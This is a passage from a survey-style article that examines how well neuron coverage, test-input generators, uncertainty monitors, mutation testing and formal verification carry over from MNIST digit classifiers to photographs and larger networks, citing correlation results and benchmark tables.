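The study then calculated the correlation between coverage and each score for every network and attack, at each of four thresholds. This gave 64 results for each of the three qualities, including naturalness, which was measured on only four networks but in two ways. Higher coverage correlated strongly (at least 0.7) with better fault detection in two of the 64 results, with better naturalness in one and with better balance in three.

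The table below also includes weak correlations, which shows how much the results depend on the data. The first number in each cell is the number of results in which higher coverage went with a better score, and the second is the number in which it went with a worse one. The remaining results were zero or had no value.

| Data | Fault detection | Naturalness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 better, 19 worse | Not measured | 22 better, 10 worse |
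| CIFAR-10 | 11 better, 5 worse | 14 better, 18 worse | 9 better, 7 worse |
| Driving | 2 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 26 worse | 8 better, 3 worse |

Many of these correlations are small enough to be chance, but higher coverage more often went with fewer faults detected on digits and with more on CIFAR-10. Results also differed between two similar digit classifiers. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack at t = 0.2, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was −0.23 for a network with five hidden layers and 0.76 for one with ten. A study of a single digit classifier could therefore have found either a negative or a positive correlation.

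Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes a suite worse in all three ways. This conclusion is too strong for balance, because most of the correlations between coverage and balance were positive, though usually weak. Raising coverage can still make a suite less balanced. When they altered 300 correctly classified digits, 30 from each class, to raise coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of the altered digits as eights. Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits do, so making a digit look more like an eight to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

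Some of the negative correlations between coverage and fault detection may come from the attack pursuing two goals at once, and not from high coverage itself. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on the second goal to 35% with the highest weight. But coverage also had no strong positive link with any of the three qualities in suites made by DeepXplore. The safest conclusion is that coverage had no reliable link with good tests, not that it does harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless.

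### Ordinary mistakes and diverse images

Networks also misclassify unaltered images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether coverage helps find these mistakes on six combinations of network and dataset, including LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

Counting misclassified images can overstate the number of faults, because a hundred misread sevens may all have the same cause. The study therefore grouped misclassified images that had similar visual features and similar wrong labels, and counted each group as one fault. To check the grouping, it retrained two of the networks, ResNet20 and a 12-layer network, on 85% of the images in a group. Both then did much better on the rest of that group than on other groups. The 12-layer network's average accuracy was 67% on the rest of the same group and 28% on the others. The groups therefore seem to reflect partly separate causes.

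The study compared coverage with *geometric diversity*, which ignores the network being tested. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of features, and these lists form the rows of a matrix V. The diversity of the set is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square and G is 1. Images at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly the same, so G is only 0.01.

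For each combination, the researchers drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, which gave 30 results for each measure. Geometric diversity had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30. The coverage criteria did much worse:

| Measure | Significant positive results out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
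| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Two results in 30 is not much more than chance would produce. The few successes also depended on the network. The likelihood version of surprise coverage had significant results only for LeNet-5 and ResNet20, not for LeNet-1, LeNet-4 or the 12-layer network.

Geometric diversity looks much more promising, but the comparison may favour it because the study used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to group the faults. The researchers checked for one form of this bias by grouping all the test images, not just the misclassified ones. Samples that covered more of these general groups did not contain significantly more faults, which makes the bias less likely but does not rule it out. Two other diversity measures also did worse than geometric diversity. One based on standard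 deviation had a significant positive correlation in only 10 of 30 results, and one based on file compression did not rise even when the researchers added more classes to a sample.

A set of images has the same geometric diversity whichever network is being tested, so a diversity score cannot show which parts of a particular network the images have missed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) recommends using measures that depend on the network's structure alongside measures that do not.

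### Neural Coverage

One response to these failures was to design a better criterion. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue that thresholds discard too much information and that neurons in a layer work together. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), has no threshold and instead measures how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how the outputs vary together.

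For a layer with m neurons, NLC takes the covariance of every pair of neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values, divides by m², and then sums the results over all layers:

NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on large image classifiers and a text classifier, using MNIST only for an illustration. In one experiment they compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with two suites, of 10,000 and 100,000 images, made by adding noise to just 100 of those test images. They assumed that a good criterion should rank the original test images first, the larger noisy suite second and the smaller one last.

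On ResNet50, NLC scored the original images at 1.03, the larger noisy suite at 0.47 and the smaller one at 0.05, which is the expected order. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose over the training data by 2.15 percentage points for the original images, 4.54 for the larger noisy suite and 2.52 for the smaller one. Neuron coverage therefore rated many near-copies of 100 images above 10,000 different images.

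### More tests, less coverage

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) questions whether NLC is a coverage criterion. Adding a test to a suite should never lower the suite's coverage, because the earlier tests have still run, but under NLC's formula it can.

Suppose a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite gets a lower score even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

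Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so they update the score only when a new input raises it. In the example, NLC would ignore +5 and −5, and the score would stay at 100. But Kim and colleagues show that the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 0 to 25, and then only to 62.5, instead of 100, when +10 and −10 are added.

To measure this effect, they shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. An effect of this size could reverse the ranking of two test suites with similar scores, but it is too small to explain why NLC was more than twice as high for the original images as for either noisy suite.

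The critique raises two further problems with the formula. The final layer supplied more than 89% of the total score, so NLC reflects little of what happens in the other layers. Summing the covariances also hides which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures a volume much as geometric diversity does, but acknowledge that this would not solve the problems with order or falling scores.

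NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues argue that a maximum would mean little because nobody can eliminate all of a network's errors, and they advise developers to make the score as high as they can. They also note that a score of 100% can be misleading. With a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone gave ResNet50 full neuron coverage, so no further test could raise it. This is a fair objection to the older criteria, but it does not solve the problem with NLC.

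Two of the critique's authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a rival to NLC. But readers can easily check the arithmetic in the example for themselves.

### What counts as a better test suite?

The two groups also disagree about how to judge a criterion. Yuan and colleagues assumed that suites with more varied images, or more images that the network misclassifies, should get higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage, diversity and fault detection are different things. A suite containing only unusual cases might reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested.

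Kim and colleagues offer two counterexamples. The first concerns images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues had ranked a set of 1,000 such images below the full set of 10,000 test images. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier and counted how many each set of images exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44 and the altered images 46. This is weak evidence against the original ranking, because the difference is only two and Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set rather than 1,000 images.

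In the second counterexample, suites of noisy copies made from 100 well-chosen or even random images produced average patterns of neuron activity very close to those of the full test set, while suites made from 100 similar images did not. Whether noisy copies are less diverse therefore depends on how one chooses the originals and measures diversity. But average activity is a lenient standard, since a small suite can match it and still miss rare images that cause errors.

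Kim and colleagues recommend comparisons that avoid such assumptions. Researchers can build each test suite by adding tests to the previous one, or check whether suites with higher coverage expose more known faults.

### Uses that remain

Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero can still reveal one gap in testing, which is any ReLU that outputs zero on every test image. Such a neuron has never influenced an answer, so the tests have not checked the weights that lead out of it. But coverage is a very low standard, because a neuron has to switch on only once to count as covered, and a small set of digits can switch on almost every neuron in a small classifier.

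Coverage can also guide a search for failures, and here the two groups largely agree. Kim and colleagues call this part of the original study properly designed and accept that NLC is useful for generating tests. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test images and repeatedly changed their brightness, position, texture and other qualities. They kept a changed image if it raised the chosen criterion, and stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. These are the results for ResNet50:

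| Guide | CIFAR-10: misclassified / kept | ImageNet: misclassified / kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| K-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 743 / 889 | 24 / 31 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC found the most failures on both datasets, while the three older criteria in the table found fewer than random changes did. Surprise coverage did especially badly on ImageNet because it compares each new image with the whole training set, so there was time to try very few changes. A criterion that is practical for a digit classifier can therefore be too slow for a large network.

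The comparison with random changes is not entirely fair, because the guided searches rejected images that had changed too much and the random search did not. Even in the guided searches, a misclassified image is a real failure only if it still matches its label.

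## Do test generators that work on digits also work on photographs?

A test generator's success on digits is a poor guide to its success on photographs. A generator that finds failures for nearly every digit may find them for only a third of photographs, and one scored 100% on photographs by producing invalid images, some of them plain black. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four well-known tools: DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SinVAD. The tools make their images in very different ways, which are easiest to see by following one digit through each, such as a handwritten 5 that a classifier reads correctly.

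### One digit, four generators

DeepHunter mutates pixels. It picks the 5 from a queue of starting images and makes shifted, rotated, brighter or noisier copies. It discards copies that have changed too much and runs the network on the rest. If a copy raises a coverage score, DeepHunter adds it to the queue for further changes. After a few rounds, the network may label a tilted, faded 5 as a 6.

DeepFault looks for suspicious neurons, meaning those that are active mostly when the network makes mistakes. One of its three measures, Ochiai, gives each neuron the score

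S = f / √(F × (f + p))

DeepFault gives each neuron a suspiciousness score of f/√(F × (f + p)), where F is the number of images the network misread, f is how many of those switched the neuron on, and p is how many correctly read images did so. Suppose the network misread 100 digits. A neuron that was on for 80 of them and for 20 correctly read digits scores 80/√(100 × 100) = 0.8. If it was on for 1,520 correctly read digits instead of 20, it scores only 0.2. DeepFault then slightly changes the pixels of an image, such as a 5, to increase the activity of the most suspicious neurons. The result looks like the same 5 with faint noise.

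AdvGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces a pattern of changes to add to the 5, and the discriminator learns to distinguish altered digits from real ones. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator labels the altered digit as real and the classifier misclassifies it. Once trained, the generator can alter a new digit in one pass.

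SinVAD uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and whose decoder turns such a list back into an image. The possible lists make up the latent space. Starting from an image of a 5, SinVAD adds a random amount to one number in its list, decodes the result, and keeps changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Such searches commonly measure this closeness as the classifier's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other. If the classifier gives 0.90 to "5" and 0.06 to "6", its second choice, the difference is 0.84. A negative difference counts as a mistake. However, the changes can alter the pen strokes. The lower curve of the 5 may gradually close until the digit looks like a 6, and then the classifier may be right to answer "6".

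### The 2025 comparison

Mzoughi and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on MNIST, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and EfficientNetB3 on ImageNet-1K, whose photographs they used at 300 by 300 pixels. They took 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, in ten groups of 100, and ran the generators with default settings. They used four main measures:

- **Faults found** is the share of starting images for which the generator produced at least one image that the network misclassified.
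- **Naturalness** is the distance between the original and altered images according to features from another network, AlexNet. Lower is better.
- **Diversity** is the standard deviation of the size of the changes.
- **Time** is the average number of seconds per image.

Each cell below gives the results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in that order.

| Generator | Faults found (%) | Naturalness (lower is better) | Diversity | Time (seconds) |
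|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 99.1 / 83.8 / 32.0 | 0.12 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.72 / 0.10 | 15.6 / 25.2 / 60 |
| SinVAD | 89.0 / 52.3 / 100 | 0.29 / 0.56 / 0.94 | 1.45 / 4.93 / 0 | 57.6 / 87 / 540 |
| DeepHunter | 71.4 / 72.0 / 34.0 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 1.81 / 4.56 | 2.2 / 46.3 / 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1.0 / 90.0 / 42.6 | 0.17 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.02 / 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.2 / 1.0 / 743 |

Excluding SinVAD, the ranking of tools by faults found on ImageNet is the exact reverse of the ranking on MNIST. AdvGAN falls from first to last, and DeepFault rises from last to first. SinVAD's 100% score on ImageNet is meaningless because its VAE could not produce valid photographs. DeepHunter produces the least natural images on digits but the most natural on both sets of photographs. DeepFault is the fastest tool on digits but takes about 4,000 times as long on ImageNet, where AdvGAN is the fastest.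 Diversity is the most stable measure, with the tools ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The results also depend on how faults are counted. DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of the CIFAR-10 starting images, but the network misclassified only 6% of the images DeepHunter generated from them. On ImageNet, the network misclassified 2% of the generated images. These lower figures would matter more to a tester who has to inspect every generated image.

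The networks may have contributed to the reversals too, since they changed along with the datasets. Default settings may also explain DeepFault's 1% on MNIST. It changed a digit by 0.13 on average, compared with 7.85 for a CIFAR-10 image, so it may have altered the digits too little to fool the network.

The naturalness and diversity measures are also weak. An ordinary 5 in someone else's handwriting might score badly on naturalness because it differs from the starting image. The diversity score depends only on how large the changes are, so a tool could score well by fading the same digit by different amounts. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) recommend in *GIST* that testers count types of fault instead, using Aghababaeyan and colleagues' method to group the faults.

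Some findings carry over from digits to photographs. *FuzzInsight* tests 21 configurations of a tool based on DeepHunter, each on MNIST, house numbers, traffic signs and CIFAR-100. The choice of coverage criterion made little difference to the results, but the average time ranged from about two hours for the fastest criterion to 52 for the slowest. Retraining on the generated images raised accuracy on other images produced the same way by 62 to 87 percentage points, while accuracy on the ordinary test images fell by 0.37 points on average. The retrained networks had learned to handle alterations such as fog and blur, though not necessarily other kinds. Even the photographs in CIFAR-100 are only 32 by 32 pixels, so these results may not extend to larger ones.

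### When a misclassified image is not a failure

Generators usually rely on the assumption that an altered 5 is still a 5. Mzoughi and colleagues did not ask people to check this. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label images from five generators. Each image went to two people, who could choose a class or mark the image as invalid, meaning that it did not belong to the dataset. The study left out images if the two people disagreed about whether they were valid.

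All the digit tests started from an image of a 5, and all the ImageNet tests from an image of a pizza. The networks had misclassified every generated image. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of generated images that people recognised as valid, and the second is the percentage of those that still showed the original class.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
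|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SinVAD | A point in latent space | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | The curves that outline a digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | Not tested |

All the SinVAD digits that people agreed on were readable, but 42% of them no longer looked like a 5. If the same share applied to the 2025 comparison, SinVAD's MNIST score would fall from 89% to about 52%, although other tools' scores might fall too.

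DeepJanus kept the label on 93% of valid images for MNIST and 9% for the house numbers. The number of classes cannot explain this difference, because both datasets show the same ten digits. DeepJanus redraws digits as black and white shapes, which suits MNIST much better than photographs. House numbers were also harder for people to judge, who agreed about validity on 68% to 76% of them, compared with at least 93% of the MNIST digits.

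The ImageNet results are much less certain because each generator produced only 20 images. SinVAD's 60% means six valid pizzas out of the ten images where people agreed, which is still much better than the black images from 2025. Riccio and Tonella had replaced SinVAD's VAE with BigGAN, a large generator of photographs, so the VAE was probably a bigger obstacle than the search method.

Checking images by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Both use a VAE trained on the original dataset and reject images that it reconstructs badly. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time overall, but their mistakes differed between datasets. On MNIST, one of them, DAIV, rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people accepted, often because the background was not quite black. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including six that people rejected.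 A VAE trained on varied photographs can apparently reconstruct almost any image, whether or not it shows a real object.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared diffusion models with VAEs and GANs, using the same search method for all three. For each dataset, they generated 100 starting images with each model and altered the ones the classifier got right. They then asked two people to label each image that fooled the classifier.

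The table shows how many images people recognised as valid and placed in the intended class. The two numbers in each cell are for small and large initial changes to the latent list.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
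| ImageNet pizzas | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

With large changes, the diffusion model did worst on both kinds of digit and best on all the photographs. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would have chosen the GAN, which found 5 genuine failures on CIFAR-10, compared with 37 for the diffusion model. With small changes, the diffusion model was slightly ahead even on MNIST, but none of the three generators found more than 6 failures there.

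Part of this difference comes from how the models were trained. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, which had learned from colour images before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each dataset. They trained the other digit models from scratch. The diffusion model is also slower, taking almost a second to generate one MNIST digit, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for the VAE.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random search with gradients. Its tool, HyNeA, first generates an image of, say, a hammerhead shark. It then attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model and adjusts the copy's weights for that one image. The adjustments push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the picture close to the original.

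Weissl and colleagues tested HyNeA on ten ImageNet classes, on faces, and on a system that detects objects in road scenes. HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier generators in similar time, and people rated its images as up to 90% more realistic. They did not test it on digits, and the results of Maryam and colleagues give little reason to expect a diffusion model's advantage to extend to digits.

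Other recent work still covers both digits and photographs. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces LATTE, a latent-space generator, and evaluates it on five datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet. The evaluation counts failures and measures semantic drift, which is how far an image's meaning has moved from the original.

### Deliberately ambiguous digits

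Some digits have no single right label. A useful monitor should raise an alarm for these too, but ordinary test sets contain few of them. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test images for which a classifier's uncertainty was highest and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Many of the others were clear digits that were hard for the network to classify.

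AmbiGuess is a generator built to supply more ambiguous images. For each pair of digits, such as 3 and 8, it trains autoencoders that place the two classes in separate clusters of the latent space. It then decodes points from the gap between the clusters into images. A discriminator estimates how likely each image is to belong to each of the two classes, and the test set includes only images for which these two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

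Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits gave the more likely label to 53% of the ambiguous test images. For 95% of them, the network's top two answers were the two intended digits, which suggests that the images combine features of both. Weiss and colleagues checked 300 of the images themselves but did not run a study with other people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes why such studies matter. People often could not recognise the images that earlier methods generated to influence human perception, and they answered almost at random. The paper uses a diffusion model to make more natural digits near the boundaries between a network's classes.

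Weiss and colleagues used their ambiguous digits to compare 16 monitors. They also tested the monitors on adversarial images, corrupted images, and invalid images from the wrong dataset. They repeated the tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. For the invalid images, they gave the digit classifier pictures of clothes and the clothes classifier digits.

The score is the probability that a monitor rates a random difficult input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell lists the score for digits first, then the score for clothes.

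| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the network's confidences | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| DeepGini | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.90 | Not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Surprise (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
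| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

No monitor was best at everything. The surprise monitor, which uses a version of the distance behind surprise coverage, was among the best on unfamiliar inputs but worse than guessing on ambiguous ones. This is partly because the training data included ambiguous images, so they were no longer surprising. A system trained on few such images might react differently.

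The autoencoder's results clearly show the risk of relying on MNIST. It detected clothes among digits almost perfectly but did no better than chance at detecting digits among clothes. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on complex images also learns to reconstruct simple ones. The automatic validators probably accepted every ImageNet picture for a similar reason.

### Ranking images by uncertainty

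A monitor's score can also help a tester decide which images to label first. Labelling 10,000 new images takes a lot of work, so a tester may start with those about which the network is least certain. DeepGini, one of the scores in the table, is simple to calculate. If pₖ is the network's confidence in class k,

DeepGini = 1 − Σ pₖ²

A digit with probabilities of 0.98 for "5" and 0.02 for "6" scores about 0.04, while one with 0.5 for each scores 0.5 and goes to the front of the queue.

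Two even simpler scores, the network's highest confidence and the gap between its top two confidences, came within 0.01 of DeepGini in every column of the table. Averaging 20 networks hardly helped with ambiguous images, though it did help with corrupted ones. A more elaborate method for ranking digits should therefore have to beat these baselines. The table measures how well a score separates difficult images from ordinary ones, which is closely related to, but not the same as, how quickly a ranked list reveals mistakes.

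A weakness of all these scores is that they rank confident mistakes last. A strong adversarial attack can raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer almost to 1. The scores can also rank ambiguous images first. Weiss and colleagues point out that these images should come last if the tester wants new training data, because more training cannot remove the uncertainty in an image that fits two classes.

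### Planting artificial faults

Mutation testing scores a set of tests by whether it can detect faults that someone has planted. In ordinary software, a tool makes many copies of a program with one small change in each, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A test kills one of these mutants if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − mutants that behave exactly like the original)

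If a tool makes 50 mutants, two of them behave like the original and the tests kill 36, the score is 36/48, or 75%.

Two tools, MuNN and DeepMutation, applied mutation testing to neural networks in 2018, and both used MNIST classifiers. Both make mutants by changing a trained network, for example by deleting a neuron or altering weights. DeepMutation also makes mutants by changing the network's design or the training data before training, for example by mislabeling some digits.

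In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) argue that much of this is not mutation testing. They compare training to a programmer revising a program until it passes a set of tests. The training images are the tests, so changing their labels changes the tests, not the program. This objection is partly about terminology, since wrong labels can still produce a faulty network, and it is reasonable to ask whether a separate test set would reveal the fault.

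Their other objections are stronger. Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers make small mistakes, and that tests which catch small faults will also catch most complicated ones. The software that trains a network does not duplicate a layer or swap an activation function by itself, so mutants with these changes are unlikely to resemble its real faults. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Training the same network twice on the same data can produce quite different weights, while deleting one neuron may have a large effect or none.

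DeepCrime (2021) responds to the complaint about realism by basing its mutants on real faults in deep learning systems. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats mutation testing probabilistically, which suits deep learning because chance affects every trained network. Neither approach settles whether tests that catch planted faults will catch other, more complicated ones.

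Allowing for chance also means training many copies of both the original network and each mutant. That is practical for a digit classifier, but much less so for a large network trained on ImageNet.

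## How far does verification scale beyond small image classifiers?

How hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on how many inputs may change, how much they may change, the kinds of layer and the training. VNN-COMP 2026 included a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, yet most of the points the winning verifier missed were on two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Networks trained for verification now do very well on digits but much worse on photographs. For language models, the proofs so far cover small models, single layers and tiny changes.

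### Why parameter counts mislead

Ladner and colleagues list the size of the competition's networks beside the number of inputs each one takes. A few of the benchmarks show how loosely size and difficulty are connected:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Both inputs, from −2 to 2 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | All five, within small ranges |
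| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them |
| MetaRoom (indoor scenes) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Pixels, as a camera moves very slightly |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 |

Even the largest lattice network combines only 64 linear functions of two inputs. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, stacked separate computation paths into one fully connected network so that more tools could read it. This filled the weight matrices with zeros, so many of the 67 million parameters do nothing. A verifier can also split such a small input space directly. Cutting each input's range into 1,000 parts gives a million pieces, while just halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image gives about 10²³⁶.

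VGG16 classifies real photographs, but its 18 verification instances differ so much in how much of the image may change that "verified VGG16" could refer to very different tasks. In the smallest instance, only one randomly chosen pixel may change. The network's first layer processes windows of 3 by 3 pixels, so that pixel affects 9 of the layer's 50,176 positions and the rest stay fixed. In the largest, all 150,528 colour values may change.

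MetaRoom also keeps its problems manageable by allowing only tiny changes to the input. Its images have thousands of pixels, but the permitted changes come from moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it by 0.00025 degrees.

The vision transformers are hard to verify even though they are deliberately small, with narrow layers and only two or three of them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The benchmark excludes easy images, which accounts for some of the difficulty, but the α,β-CROWN team proposed it mainly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

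The competition's sentence benchmark can make language models look closer to being verified than they are. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters reads the list. The verifier checks only the classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model. The classifier's inputs are limited to the smallest box that contains the lists for a collection of rewordings, and a new rewording may fall outside that box, where the proof does not apply.

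### What makes verification slow

Searches take a long time mainly when many ReLUs are unstable, meaning they could be either on or off within the permitted set. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation needed for exact analysis as exponential in the number of unstable activations. This fits the early MNIST results of Tjeng and colleagues, where the hardest network to verify had only 500 ReLUs but most of them were unstable.

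Both the number of inputs and the radius affect how many ReLUs are unstable. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for passing a box of inputs through a layer. For a single neuron with weights w₁ to w_d, the weighted sum can move away from its value on the original image by up to

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose a neuron's weights have an average size of 0.05 and its weighted sum on the original image is 1. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.01, the sum can change by at most 0.39, so the ReLU stays on. If ε rises to 0.1, the sum can change by 3.9 and the ReLU becomes unstable. The ReLU also becomes unstable at ε = 0.01 if there are 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour photograph, because the sum can change by 1.5. Convolutional neurons avoid this in early layers because each takes input from only a small window, but the windows widen with depth,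 and the uncertainty from each layer feeds into the next.

The kind of layer matters because branch and bound can remove the approximation from a ReLU completely, but not from a curved function such as the sigmoid. However many times a verifier splits the sigmoid's input range, each piece still needs an approximation, though a tighter one.

### Varying one factor at a time

Networks from different papers usually differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows which difference slowed the verifier down. Dong Xu, David Shriver, Matthew Dwyer and Sebastian Elbaum introduced GDVB in 2020 to deal with this. It takes a trained "seed" network and produces related networks with different numbers of layers and neurons per layer. It can also vary the properties by changing the radius and the image at the centre.

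Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, used GDVB to make 60 problems from CIFAR-10. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, made 90 from MNIST, with 16 properties that differ in radius and centre. Both sets took more computation than the benchmarks common in earlier studies. MNIST can therefore still supply hard problems if researchers choose the networks and radii for that purpose. The 2024 paper likens the difficulty of verification to that of logic puzzles, which can be very easy to solve whatever their size.

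If verification time in a family of networks grows fivefold each time the number of layers doubles, and the other factors stay fixed, it is reasonable to estimate the time for an untested depth between two tested ones. Extrapolating to a photograph classifier is much riskier, because the number of inputs, the perturbation radius and the training also change.

A timeout gives only a minimum for an instance's difficulty, so the hardest instances provide the least information about the trend. Each new network shape also needs its own training run, so chance differences between runs can look like effects of size.

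### Training a network to be verified

Certified training makes verification easier by changing the network. The usual method, interval bound propagation, computes interval bounds for every training image and penalises the network for the worst result those bounds allow.

Suppose that, over all permitted versions of an image of a 5, the bounds put the score for "5" between 2 and 6 and the score for "6" between 1 and 3. On the unaltered image, the scores are 4 and 2. With only these two classes, ordinary training uses the real margin, 4 − 2 = 2, and the loss is

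log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13

Interval-based training uses the lowest score for "5" and the highest for "6". The margin is then 2 − 3 = −1, and the loss is

log(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.31

Training can reduce this loss by narrowing the intervals or by moving them apart, and either change makes the network easier to verify later. But the intervals are loose, so training also penalises failures that could never happen, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

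Training with linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report the explanation, from earlier research, that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

The best recent methods mix interval bounds with attacks. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on PGD attacks. They then train a "student" of the same design with the loss

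(1 − λ) × distillation loss + λ × interval loss

The distillation loss measures how far the student's confidences on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. λ sets the balance in the mixed loss, and small values work best. When Melis and colleagues lowered λ from 0.05 towards 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Although the mixed loss guarantees nothing by itself, the certified accuracy is still based on proofs, because α,β-CROWN checks the finished network on each test image.

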